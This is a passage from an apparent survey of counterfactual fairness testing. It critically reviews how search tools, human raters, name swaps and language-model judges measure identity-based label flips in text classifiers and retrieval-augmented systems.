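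Changing only a search's starting points also changes how many discriminatory records it finds. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a second model on a copy of the data with the protected fields altered, then started the search from records on which the two models disagreed. With these starting points, four existing search tools found an average of 3,038 discriminatory records instead of 1,803. They note that the number found grows linearly with the number of discriminatory records at the start. This is an improvement for someone who needs examples for retraining, but it is also a reason to ignore the totals when judging how unfair a model is.

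### ExpGA: evolving texts without gradients

ADF needs the classifier's gradients, which companies selling access to a classifier rarely reveal. *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) presents ExpGA, a search that needs only the output probabilities. It chooses seeds using explanation scores, then alters them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection.

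For text, ExpGA uses SHAP, an explanation method that scores each word's contribution to a prediction. It ranks the words by these scores and keeps the text as a seed if an identity term is among about the top 20. The idea is that changing a word like "actress" is more likely to change the label if that word contributed a lot to the prediction. The researchers set the cut-off so that roughly 20% of texts would qualify.

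From each seed, the algorithm makes 20 variants by replacing neutral words with similar ones. The seed and its variants form the first generation, which evolves as follows:

1. Measure fitness. ExpGA writes two versions of each text with opposite identity terms, such as "actor" and "actress". The fitness is the score gap between them.
2. Select. The algorithm draws texts for the next generation with probabilities proportional to their fitness. If three texts have score gaps of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.10, their chances in each draw are 60%, 20% and 20%.
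3. Cross. Pairs of texts exchange a stretch of words. The texts all descend from the same seed, so the stretches fit.
4. Mutate. Each neutral word has a 5% chance of turning into a similar word.
5. Check whether the two versions of each new text receive different labels, and record those that do. Then begin the next generation, up to a total of 20.

Some words for people have no opposite-gender counterpart, so ExpGA adds a gender word before them. In a review that calls a director "a master of pace", it compares "male master" with "female master". Both versions gain a word, which avoids the weakness of MT-NLP's insertions.

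Fan and colleagues tested ExpGA on two sentiment classifiers for film reviews: a convolutional neural network, which detects short patterns of words, and logistic regression, a much simpler method based on a weighted sum. They started from 1,000 texts in each dataset, IMDB (averaging 210 words per review) and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST, averaging 19). The table gives the success rate, meaning the share of checked texts that were discriminatory.

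| Dataset and attribute | Convolutional network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gender | 5.60% | 1.66% |
| IMDB, country | 1.46% | 1.49% |
| SST, gender | 2.29% | 5.65% |
| SST, country | 5.40% | 4.74% |

ExpGA's rates, from about 1.5% to 5.7%, are not directly comparable with ADF's 92.1%. ADF's figure covers variants of texts that were already discriminatory, while ExpGA's covers every text it checked, most of them descended from seeds whose predictions had never flipped. ExpGA also compares one pair of opposite terms, whereas ADF tries every term on its list, and the tasks differ.

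#### The comparison with MT-NLP

Fan and colleagues conclude, based on gender in the IMDB reviews, that on text ExpGA is at least five times as efficient as MT-NLP and twice as effective.

| Classifier | Tool | Texts checked | Discriminatory | Success rate | Seconds per discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | ExpGA | 44,381 | 2,477 | 5.60% | 16.4 |
| Convolutional network | MT-NLP | 174,183 | 1,111 | 0.64% | 90.7 |
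| Logistic regression | ExpGA | 77,898 | 1,292 | 1.66% | 13.3 |
| Logistic regression | MT-NLP | 174,183 | 1,322 | 0.76% | 76.3 |

However, they copied MT-NLP's results from the paper that introduced it because its code was unavailable. The classifiers were trained separately and the starting texts were different. These differences alone could change the success rates. The times also depend on the computers used.

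Even if both methods were run on the same classifiers and computers, a higher success rate would not mean that ExpGA estimates bias better. MT-NLP edits existing reviews without changing their neutral words, so its rates of 0.64% and 0.76% reflect reviews that people wrote. ExpGA first selects reviews in which an identity term has a large influence, then generates new texts from those with the largest score gaps, so it should find more flips per text. The comparison does suggest that ExpGA would be the better choice for collecting faults, especially if the classifier's internals are hidden.

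### The worst case and the typical case

The best argument for searching is that random sampling misses rare faults. Suppose one comment in 2,000 would flip. A random sample of 1,000 comments would miss them all about 61% of the time, and the tester might conclude that the classifier doesn't have the fault. A website that handles a million comments a day would receive about 500 of them daily. A search can find an example in far fewer attempts, and a single confirmed pair proves that the classifier has the fault.

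Random sampling is more informative than search when a test finds no flips. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen comments flips, the tester can be 95% confident that the true flip rate is below about 0.3%. An unsuccessful search gives no such limit, because the algorithm may have searched in the wrong places or stopped too early.

A search also finds texts that the classifier may never receive. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, argue that search tools for tabular data can produce records that break real-world constraints, such as a loan approved for a 10-year-old, and can therefore misjudge a model's fairness. Their tool trains a generator to imitate real records and searches its output for discriminatory ones. This made the records about 20% more realistic on their measures. The number of discriminatory records found still can't be read as a rate, because the tool targets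 the region near the model's decision boundary, where flips are most likely.

General instability is a bigger problem for a search than for an ordinary swap test, because a search can move toward inputs where the classifier is unstable. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let their search for synonym flips change up to six other words instead of two, it succeeded for 98.7% of test sentences on BERT and needed only 1.4 changes on average. A similar search could probably find flips for many pairs of words, whether or not they refer to people. As a control, a tester could repeat the search from the same texts with a neutral pair such as "film" and "movie" and compare the two success rates. The experiments with ADF and ExpGA had no such control.

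To measure bias, as in their test of "actor" and "actress", Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead averaged over all the altered sentences. Across all their gendered pairs, they turned a few dozen original sentences into over 2.3 million, and the averages showed a bias in line with that on the full test set. This is a good sign for the method, though the altered sentences still cover only a few topics because they come from so few originals.

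Sampling real text is the better way to estimate how often a system's decisions would change in use. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests 18 large language models that assess customer-service staff, using 3,000 real call-centre transcripts. Basu and Chakraborty give its flip rates as 5.4% to 13%. These rates apply to similar transcripts, whereas ADF's totals do not apply to any recognisable set of comments. However, the transcripts are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

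#### Choosing texts in order to estimate

An algorithm can also choose inputs strategically without looking for the worst case. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish red teaming, which looks for failures without estimating how common they are, from auditing, which estimates a defined property of a system. Their tool, BAFA, estimates the difference between two groups in how well a classifier ranks texts, for example how reliably it scores toxic comments above harmless ones. This measures group fairness rather than counting flips, and it requires labelled texts.

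BAFA sends the classifier a few texts and records the scores. It then trains two imitation models that both fit those scores, one with the largest possible difference between the groups and the other with the smallest. The true difference should lie between these two values. BAFA then queries the texts on which the imitation models disagree most, since those scores are the most useful for ruling one of them out. It repeats the process as the range narrows.

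On news comments, using a classifier that the researchers had deliberately made very biased, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries to estimate the difference to within 0.02. Ordinary stratified sampling, which draws a set share from each group, needed 5,956. For GPT-4.1-mini, guessing people's occupations from biographies, the figures were 340 and 1,748, but the real difference was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 is relatively large. A similar method for flips would have to estimate a flip rate over a fixed collection of texts, instead of adding texts whenever it found a flip.

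### Search methods for language models

Testers rarely have access to the gradients of commercial language models, so ADF cannot run on them directly. *MAFT* (2024) keeps ADF's two stages but estimates the gradients from the model's outputs. Its published algorithm works on records made up of separate fields. For a record with 13 fields, the estimate might take a dozen or so extra queries per step. Estimating gradients for an 80-word comment, with each word represented by 50 numbers, would take thousands, and a commercial service accepts only words, not slightly altered embeddings.

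*HInter* searches over combinations of identity terms in existing text, and is one of several newer tools that search for something other than neutral words. Across 18 models, including BERT, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, changing two attributes at once altered the output for 14.61% of its inputs. In 16.62% of those cases, neither change had any effect by itself. Testing one attribute at a time would have missed one such case, a film review that GPT-3.5 still labeled "negative" when only "people" became "trans women" or only "British" became "Pakistani", but labeled "positive" when both changed.

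HInter leaves words outside its dictionary unchanged, so its rate is more informative about the original texts than ADF's totals are. But the dictionary also has faults. In another example, the tool changes "cute" to "manly" in praise of a children's film and treats this as a change to a person's body type. The word describes the film, so the resulting flip is weak evidence of discrimination.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searches over attributes. A language model reads 30 representative inputs from a task, such as loan applications, and suggests characteristics that might affect the decisions. The method then tests each one on pairs of inputs and counts how often the decision flips in each direction. It keeps a characteristic only if the difference between the two counts is statistically significant after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. It also discards characteristics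 that the tested model often mentions in its written reasoning, because the aim is to find hidden influences. This is a sounder way to search because random flips or a longer list of characteristics should not by themselves produce more findings.

Language models can also write the test texts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one to generate pairs of prompts from a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity in gay men and straight men. The pairs do not depend on the tested model's answers, so the method does not search for failures.

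*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (2026), by contrast, describes a true search, but for biased answers rather than flips. If a prompt gets an acceptable answer, a language model rewrites it, for instance by making it more direct or by asking about differences between protected groups. The process stops at the first unacceptable answer or after five attempts. The researchers kept the 262 prompts that drew an unacceptable answer and discarded the rest, so the model that answered them would have a 100% failure rate on this set. To estimate how easily the model fails, a tester would need to keep the discarded prompts and report how many attempts each unacceptable answer took.

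## Human judgements of whether the two texts deserve the same answer

Before a tester counts a changed prediction as an error, someone has to judge the pair of texts, which can have three separate problems. The edited text may be unnatural, like "secretary of the tour car". It may be natural but differ from the original in more than the protected attribute, as when a word list turns "white house" into "black house". Or it may read well and differ only in the identity term, but still deserve a different label. Checking for one of these problems reveals little about the other two.

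### When different labels are right

A pair can be asymmetric because only one of its texts is an insult, as with "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues also expect asymmetry when a comment plays on a stereotype about one group, or attacks a group more vulnerable than the one substituted for it. Requiring equal labels for such pairs can harm the vulnerable group, because a classifier may meet the requirement by failing to flag the insult.

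They had no list of asymmetric pairs to exclude, so they measured score gaps separately on comments that people had labelled toxic and non-toxic, and relied mainly on the non-toxic ones. If a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, swapping in almost any other identity term removes the stereotype and makes the comment harmless, so almost every pair made from it is asymmetric. A swap rarely turns a harmless comment into an attack.

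The measured gaps fit this reasoning. On real comments, the average gap was 0.241 for toxic comments and 0.140 for non-toxic ones. On template sentences, where both texts always deserve the same label, the order was reversed: 0.061 for toxic sentences and 0.180 for non-toxic ones. Some of the large gap on real toxic comments may therefore come from correct responses to asymmetric pairs. But the gap on toxic templates may also be small because their insults are blunter than real ones, which would keep the scores high whichever group the sentence names.

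The workaround of concentrating on harmless comments fails for some of them. Garg and colleagues give the example of a non-toxic comment that mentions "black power", which is likely to become toxic when the phrase changes to "white power". They also expect the workaround to be less effective for sentiment, where the label separates asymmetric pairs from other pairs less neatly. A tester who uses it learns little about whether the classifier catches an insult against one group as reliably as the same insult against another.

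### Does the edited text make sense?

Soremekun and colleagues asked 205 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 30 sentences from 1 (completely nonsensical) to 10 (perfectly sensible). Ten were hand-written sentences from an existing dataset, and 20 were generated by ASTRAEA's grammars. The hand-written sentences averaged 7.8 and ASTRAEA's averaged 6.3. From the ratio of these averages, they claim that ASTRAEA's sentences are 81% as semantically valid as human-written ones. This does not mean that 81% of ASTRAEA's sentences made sense. Because the scale starts at 1, even sentences that every worker rated completely nonsensical would have come out as 13% as valid.

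It is more useful to compare ASTRAEA's own sentences with each other. The ten that had caused fairness violations averaged 6.5 and the ten that had not averaged 6.1, so the violations don't seem to come mainly from nonsensical sentences. But the participants never saw the two texts of a pair together, and nobody asked them whether a classifier should treat the two alike.

The ratings of BiasFinder's texts have the same limit. Two native English speakers scored 384 of them for each attribute from 1 (not fluent) to 3 (fluent). The texts for country averaged 3.00, those for gender 2.61 and those for occupation 1.77, while MT-NLP's texts for gender averaged 2.03. The occupation average is below 2, the middle of the scale, but BiasFinder's developers took the middle to be 1.5 and so counted the occupation texts as passable. These texts, the least fluent of the three sets, also produced by far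 the most flips on film reviews.

Poor edits can cause false alarms. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers inspected 967 failures flagged by automatic tests and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. The tests used many kinds of edit besides identity swaps, and the researchers sampled evenly across models, tasks and metamorphic relations, so 62% is not the rate for any particular test. *LLMORPH* (2026), a companion paper on the testing tool, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

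### Nine judges for each pair

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues asked people whether the two texts in a pair should be treated equally. They made 720 pairs from real online comments: 240 with word lists, 240 with a model trained to rewrite mentions of a group, and 240 with the language model GPT-3. A third of the pairs swapped men and women, a third Christians and Muslims, and a third Black and white people. Nine workers in the United States judged each pair.

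The workers imagined a content moderator who deletes one of the two comments and keeps the other. They could answer that this would be unfair whichever comment was deleted, that it would be acceptable to delete one particular comment but not the other, or that it would be acceptable to delete either. In separate questions, they judged whether the group had changed as intended, whether the rest of the content was the same, and whether one comment was more factually correct. The table gives each answer's share of all answers and, in brackets, the share of pairs for which it won the vote.

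| How the pair was made | Unfair to delete only one | Group changed as intended | Other content the same | Equally factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 85.9% (97.5%) | 89.3% (95.0%) | 88.1% (100%) | 73.0% (84.1%) |
| Trained rewriting model | 85.2% (96.2%) | 79.2% (85.4%) | 79.2% (91.2%) | 76.2% (87.5%) |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% (93.7%) | 81.9% (89.5%) | 78.4% (87.9%) | 78.5% (89.1%) |

Workers' votes on content and on equal treatment did not always agree. They voted that the content was the same apart from the protected attribute in all 240 word-list pairs, but in six of those pairs they did not think it unfair to delete only one comment. In at least 14 GPT-3 pairs, they voted for equal treatment but did not vote that the content was the same. Word lists did worst on factual accuracy, partly because they produced comments that call Barack Obama white.

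The majority votes hide some disagreement among the workers. For the word-list pairs, about one answer in seven went against equal treatment. If that chance had been the same for every pair, the majority would have opposed equal treatment for about one pair in 240. It did so for six, so some pairs were more contested than others. The majority favored equal treatment least often for swaps between Black and white people (92.9%) and most often for swaps between Christians and Muslims (97.9%).

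Pilot runs had attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, so the researchers admitted only workers who gave the intended answer for nine of ten fairly obvious pairs. This precaution was reasonable, but it may have raised the agreement by excluding people who judged the obvious pairs differently.

Workers supported equal treatment less often when the swaps were more varied. Dorner and colleagues drew another 500 pairs from a larger pool, in which a term for one attribute could be replaced with a term for another, and asked five workers about each pair. For only 78.8% of these pairs did a majority favor treating both texts the same. Workers often rejected pairs in which "boys" had been replaced with a religious group. An ordinary question to "you boys" about fishing on vacation can sound mocking when addressed to "you Hindus".

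These judgements make it possible to estimate how many flips are errors. An ordinary toxicity classifier gave different labels to 21.5% of the pairs in a pool of this kind, and to 17.9% of the pairs that workers thought deserved equal treatment. Since those make up 78.8% of the pool, flips that people would call unfair occur in about

0.788 × 17.9% ≈ 14.1% of all pairs.

Roughly two thirds of the flips were errors by the workers' standard, and the other third occurred on pairs where people would accept different labels. The estimate is rough because the two flip rates come from different samples.

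For simple swaps within one attribute, asymmetric pairs are much rarer, but flips are also rare in many tests. Suppose 25 of 1,000 pairs are asymmetric and the classifier flips on 30 pairs. Between 5 and 30 of the flips could be errors, depending on how many occur on asymmetric pairs.

One judge per pair is not enough for the difficult cases. Dorner and colleagues took 500 pairs that a single worker had judged to deserve equal treatment but for which a trained model's prediction was uncertain, and asked two more workers to judge them. In 47% of these pairs, the majority of the three workers judged that the two texts did not deserve equal treatment.

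The voting rule also matters. Dorner and colleagues mention that one could require equal treatment whenever at least one participant thinks it necessary. With nine judges, that rule would make nearly every pair a valid test, and a changed prediction on any of them would count as an error. They also warn against using their workers' answers to evaluate high-stakes systems, because the workers were neither experts in discrimination law or hate speech nor the people most directly affected.

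### What else a name gives away

Swapping one name for another usually leaves a natural text, which is why BiasFinder's texts for testing country bias received top fluency scores. But the swap may change more than the protected attribute. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of construct validity, which is how well an indicator measures the concept it stands for.

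A name can suggest several things about a person at once. In Germany, people associate "Kevin" with a lower social class, so swapping "Kevin" and a Turkish name could change the person's apparent class as well as ethnicity. A name may also hint at a person's age, because naming fashions change. What a name suggests also depends on the country. For example, Andrea and Nicola are usually boys' names in Italy and girls' names in Germany.

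Names also differ in how familiar they are. Gautam and colleagues cite a study of 100 years of Israeli population records in which about 3% of the distinct first names covered 91% of the people. Most names are therefore rare, and a classifier may have seen few examples of them in training. If a tester picks common names for one group and rare names for another, the prediction may change because of how rare the names are rather than the group they suggest.

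Black and white parents in the United States give their children many of the same names, so testers choose distinctive ones, such as Latisha and Katie in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The test therefore measures how a classifier treats people with distinctive names, who are only part of each group.

Some of the evidence against using names as a proxy for identity matters less for swap tests. Software that guesses race or ethnicity from names is wrong for 55% to 75% of people who identify as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, compared with under 10% of those who identify as white, Chinese or Korean. This is a serious fault in a study that counts, say, Black researchers by their names. A swap test has no real person behind the name, so it depends on the group that the name suggests to readers. Gautam and colleagues accept that some names may indicate perceived group better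 than identity. The tester still needs evidence of that perception from readers in the relevant country and period.

A tester can partly separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names by using many names per group, matched for how common they are. If the scores for ten names from one group differ from each other as much as the averages for two groups do, the classifier is probably reacting to individual names. BiasFinder's test for country doesn't allow this comparison, because it has only one male and one female name for each country.

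### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The idea behind a swap test is also influential in law. Under an American court ruling discussed by Phenomenal World (2019), the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have treated an employee of another race the same way, with nothing else different. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong model of discrimination. The title refers to a television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and a shop worker gives him a newspaper for free.

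Kohler-Hausmann holds that race is a system of social meanings, produced by a history that includes slavery and segregation, and that these meanings affect how people interpret everything else about a person. The argument does not depend on the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. Suppose a researcher sends an employer two job applications with the same high school diploma, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant. Because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, the employer may take the two diplomas to mean different things. The researcher could name a particular school or add a test score, but the employer may interpret those differently too. Although their papers match, the applicants differ in more than race, so the experiment does not measure the effect of race alone.

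Kohler-Hausmann still thinks such experiments can provide valuable evidence of discrimination, but argues that they convince us because we already believe that people with those credentials ought to be treated the same. In a second example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts, and the man gets fewer offers. Whether that is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers may fairly expect people to wear, which the experiment cannot settle.

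One common response is to redefine the effect of race as the effect of perceived race, since a researcher can change what an employer perceives. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) discuss this response and the widespread assumption that the effect of perceived race is the same as discrimination. The dispute is not settled. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) cites published defences of the causal approach as well as criticisms.

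Garg and colleagues reply to Kohler-Hausmann that they change words, not people. This answers the worry that nobody can change a person's race, but Kohler-Hausmann explicitly sets that worry aside. Her objection about meaning applies to words too, because "power" means something different after "black" than after "white", just as a diploma means something different to an employer depending on the applicant's race.

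The reply also has two limitations. A flip shows that the output depends on a word, but it doesn't show how the classifier would treat comments by a person of another race, who might write about other subjects or in another dialect. The flip also counts as discrimination only if the word ought to make no difference in that text, which is a moral judgement of the kind Kohler-Hausmann describes. Nearly everyone would agree that the word should make no difference in "Some people are gay", but Dorner and colleagues' workers often didn't agree about other pairs.

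Word swaps are still easier to defend than the general theory, because a tester only has to claim that two particular texts deserve the same label, not isolate the effect of race. Anyone who disagrees can point to the pair in question.

### Language models as judges of pairs

Paying nine people to judge every pair is expensive, so Dorner and colleagues trained a BERT model on 5,490 judged pairs to predict the judgements. They tested it on the 500 pairs from the larger pool. At its best setting, it recognised 46.6% of the pairs that people would allow a moderator to treat differently and 86.8% of those that deserved equal treatment. Given 500 pairs with the same mix, it would reject about 100, and about half of those would be valid tests.

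Large language models have learned far more about stereotypes, but many tend to treat all groups alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. One of their own eight tests requires a judgement close to the one a swap test needs. The model receives two phrases that differ only in the group and must select the more harmful one or mark them as equally harmful. One pair is a joke about Africans taking out loans to buy food and the same joke about Europeans, and the answer key marks the version about Africans as more harmful.

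Each of the eight tests has 1,000 questions where the groups should get different answers and 1,000 where they should get the same answer. The main score is the share of the first 1,000 that a model answers correctly, and guessing would get a third of them right. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which were nearly perfect on two older fairness benchmarks, seldom scored above 0.75. Telling models to be unbiased lowered the score in nearly every case.

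*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that developed ADF) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four value-based tests. The researchers suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore asked each model whether the group should matter in the situation before asking for a decision. This method gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

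That score covers only the questions where a difference is correct, so any prompt that makes a model more likely to report a difference can raise it. Wang and colleagues had already found that such prompts raised the score but made models worse at identifying when a difference was warranted. Both teams also compare models' answers with an answer key based on particular values, and Wang and colleagues accept that others may not share those values. Neither team's results show how often a model would agree with a panel of people.

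Where researchers have compared language models with people directly, the models usually judged one text at a time. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model gave the same hate-speech label as human annotators for 86.4% of 7,838 texts. That sounds high enough, but pairs are harder. If there were only two labels and the errors on the two texts were independent, the model would give different labels to

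2 × 0.864 × 0.136 ≈ 23.5%

of the pairs that deserve the same one. Its errors on two nearly identical texts will usually coincide, so the real figure should be lower. But a judge that is itself sensitive to identity terms will tend to make an error on just one of the two, which is the fault that the test is supposed to find in the classifier.

*AccessEval* (2025) reports rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between the scores of three language models and those of people who rated answers for disability bias. The models therefore put the answers in a similar order to the human raters, but a model could do that and still score every answer about one disability slightly too low. That error would matter a great deal in a comparison between two groups.

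Until someone measures agreement on pairs, testers can save money by having people judge only the pairs that flip. If 30 of 1,000 pairs flip, nine judges per pair would give 270 answers instead of 9,000. This would remove the false alarms but would miss asymmetric pairs to which the classifier wrongly gave the same label, such as a comment about "black power" and its "white power" counterpart both labelled harmless.

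## Tests of large language models used as classifiers

Instead of training a classifier on labelled comments, a developer can give a large language model a comment and ask it whether the comment is toxic. The tester still changes the identity term and compares the two labels. But the label also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the rule that turns the model's written answer into a label, and the model may give different answers to the same prompt.

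### From a written answer to a label

Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked three small language models for the sentiment of a text. Their program used the first "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "mixed" in each answer as the label, and treated "mixed" and "neutral" as the same. This rule would label the answer "This is hardly a positive review" as positive, so they also checked by hand that the first such word matched the model's verdict. Without that check, altering a protected attribute could appear to change the prediction when it had only changed the phrasing of the answer.

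Another option is to have the model fill in named fields with a fixed set of permitted values. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* did this and counted every other answer as invalid. Fewer than 2% of each model's answers were invalid. The researchers also checked whether invalid answers were more common for some patients than for others. A model that gives invalid answers more often for one group treats the groups differently, even when all its valid answers match.

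The wording of the prompt also affects test results. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, an audit of call-centre assessments, adding fairness reminders to the prompt generally changed the measures of unfairness by 2 to 6 points, which is large compared with flip rates of about 5% to 13%. A flip rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* includes the prompt's purpose in each test case. It reports detecting up to 60% more violations than ordinary metamorphic testing, particularly where the unfair answer depends on what the user is trying to do.

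### Separating the attribute from chance

A language model draws each word or word fragment at random from a set of probabilities, so it can label the same text differently from one run to the next. Suppose it labels a comment about Christians toxic in 10% of runs, and the same comment about Muslims toxic in 20%. If a tester runs each text once, there is an 8% chance that only the first is labeled toxic (0.10 × 0.80) and an 18% chance that only the second is (0.90 × 0.20), so the flip rate, the chance that the two labels differ, is 26%.

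To measure how often the label changes without a swap, the tester runs each text twice and compares the two labels. The Christian version, which is called toxic 10% of the time, gets two different labels in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of cases. The Muslim version, which is called toxic 20% of the time, gets two different labels in 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32% of cases. The average is 25%. Swapping the religion raises the rate of disagreement to only 26%, even though the Muslim version is twice as likely to be called toxic.

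In general, if the two chances are p and q,

flip rate between the texts = average flip rate of each text with itself + (p − q)².

Bellibatlu and colleagues, who derive this result, use the term "instability floor" for the rate at which the prediction changes when the same text is classified twice. A real effect of the protected attribute raises the flip rate above this floor by only the square of the effect, so they warn that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness.

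| Chance of "toxic", first text | Chance of "toxic", second text | Same text twice, labels differ | Two texts, labels differ | Flips to "toxic" minus flips away from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 10 points |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 56% | 40 points |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The last column shows why the direction of flips is useful. With 1,000 pairs like the one in the second row, a tester could not tell a 26% flip rate from 25%. But the tester would expect about 180 flips towards "toxic" and 80 away from it, and if the identity term made no difference, a gap of more than about 32 between those counts would be unusual. Checking whether one particular pair is affected would take roughly 200 runs of each text, enough to distinguish 10% from 20% reliably.

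Testers often try to remove the variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Srinivasan and Abdel report doing in one part of their GenFair paper. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that outputs can still vary at such settings because of the software and hardware. A zero temperature also changes what the test measures. If the model always returned its more likely label, the texts with 10% and 20% chances of a toxic label would both be labelled non-toxic every time, while texts with 49% and 51% chances would get different labels every time. Testing at the setting the deployed system uses makes the most sense.

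A model's decisions can change often between runs on the same input. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical system ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases, and its decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. A prompt that asks whether a comment is "toxic" without defining the word may also produce inconsistent decisions.

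Subtracting the baseline flip rate from run-to-run variation can reverse a ranking of models. In the call-centre audit, DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.88%, about twice Claude Sonnet 4's 5.41%, but their baselines were 9.00% and 1.33%. The swap itself therefore added about 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. The audit concludes that the models respond systematically to the swaps, which seems right, but a neutral swap is still needed to test whether an unrelated edit would have had the same effect, because repeating a prompt can't show this.

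Some services let the tester fix the random draws with a number called a seed. The pain study used the same seed for both patients in a pair, which removes some of the noise. A noise floor measured across different seeds therefore overstates the noise in those pairs, so the researchers also compared patients across different seeds. Two of the models ran on services that did not support seeds.

### Systems that search before they answer

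Many products search a collection of documents and add the closest matches to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An identity term can then affect the label directly or by changing which passages the search returns.

Oliveira and colleagues tested a retrieval-augmented sentiment classifier in 2025. They added each of 21 terms for race, gender, sexual orientation or age to 100 texts, which made 2,100 pairs of original and altered texts. For every text, the system retrieved four comments from a collection of about 140,000 online comments and passed them to the language model. The predicted sentiment changed in 18.0% of pairs for Mistral-7B, 30.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 33.0% for Nemotron 8B.

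These rates are hard to interpret as discrimination. As with MT-NLP's insertions, each pair consists of a text that mentions no group and one that does, so the extra words alone might change the label. The models also ran at a temperature of 0.1, which leaves some randomness, and the paper doesn't report how often the label changes when the same text is classified again.

In their journal follow-up, *Metamorphic Fairness Testing of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Oliveira, Vergilio and colleagues (2026) examined the stage at which the label changes arise. Adding a term changed how many of the four retrieved comments were toxic in 612 of the 2,100 pairs (29.1%). Of the 1,704 label changes across the three models, 1,266 (74.3%) occurred in pairs where that number stayed the same.

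The number of toxic comments stayed the same in 70.9% of all pairs, so about that share of the label changes would occur in those pairs even if label changes were unrelated to the number of toxic comments. Finding most label changes there therefore doesn't show that the language models, rather than the search, cause most of them. The published counts allow a better comparison.

| Model | Label changed, toxic count changed | Label changed, toxic count the same |
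|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 165 of 612 (27.0%) | 469 of 1,488 (31.5%) |
| Mistral-7B | 135 of 612 (22.1%) | 242 of 1,488 (16.3%) |
| Nemotron 8B | 138 of 612 (22.5%) | 555 of 1,488 (37.3%) |

In the table, Mistral is the only one of the three models whose label changed more often when the toxic count changed. This suggests that Oliveira and colleagues are wrong to describe it as a buffer that filters out changes in the search results. They base that description on its overall rate, which is well below 29.1%.

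The number of toxic comments is also a crude measure of what the search returned. When the researchers added "pansexual" to the review "Didn't work", the retrieved comments changed and all three models changed their label, although none of the comments was toxic either time. The models had already disagreed about the original review, which Llama labelled negative, Mistral neutral and Nemotron positive. Nemotron's error on the original shows that its problems go beyond identity terms. A tester could separate the effect of the text from that of the retrieved comments by changing the text while keeping the comments fixed, then exchanging the comments while keeping the text fixed.

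The follow-up corrects one finding of the 2025 paper, that race was the main cause of the changes. The paper based this on racial terms accounting for nearly half of the changes, but ten of the 21 terms were racial. Per pair, the search results changed most often for sexual orientation (35.6%), followed by race (28.8%), gender (27.3%) and age (21.3%). None of the three models showed a significant difference between these categories in its final labels.

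A second experiment, on open questions rather than classification, shows more clearly how a search can go wrong. One question asked what is a total waste of money that people still pay for, and Nemotron named the company Amway. With the word "Hispanic" added, the search returned passages about Hispanic identity, and the model answered with the promotion of a term for Hispanic people. Reordering the search results according to links between passages, a popular way to improve accuracy, had almost no effect on the overall rate of changed answers.

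### Two attributes at once

*HInter* records a hidden intersectional error when changing two attributes together flips a label that neither change flips alone, as happened with GPT-3.5 and the film review about "trans women" and "Pakistani" moviegoers. One-attribute tests miss such errors, but a hidden error doesn't prove that the model has a special reaction to the combination. Suppose the scores for "positive" on that review were as follows, with a threshold of 0.5:

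| | "British" | "Pakistani" |
|---|---|---|
| "people" | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| "trans women" | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Each change adds 0.06 whether or not the other is present, and together they happen to push the score over the threshold. The combination has an effect of its own only if

(score with both changes) − (score with the first) − (score with the second) + (original score)

differs from zero. Here it is 0.52 − 0.46 − 0.46 + 0.40 = 0. With a prompted model, the share of repeated runs that end in "positive" can serve as the score.

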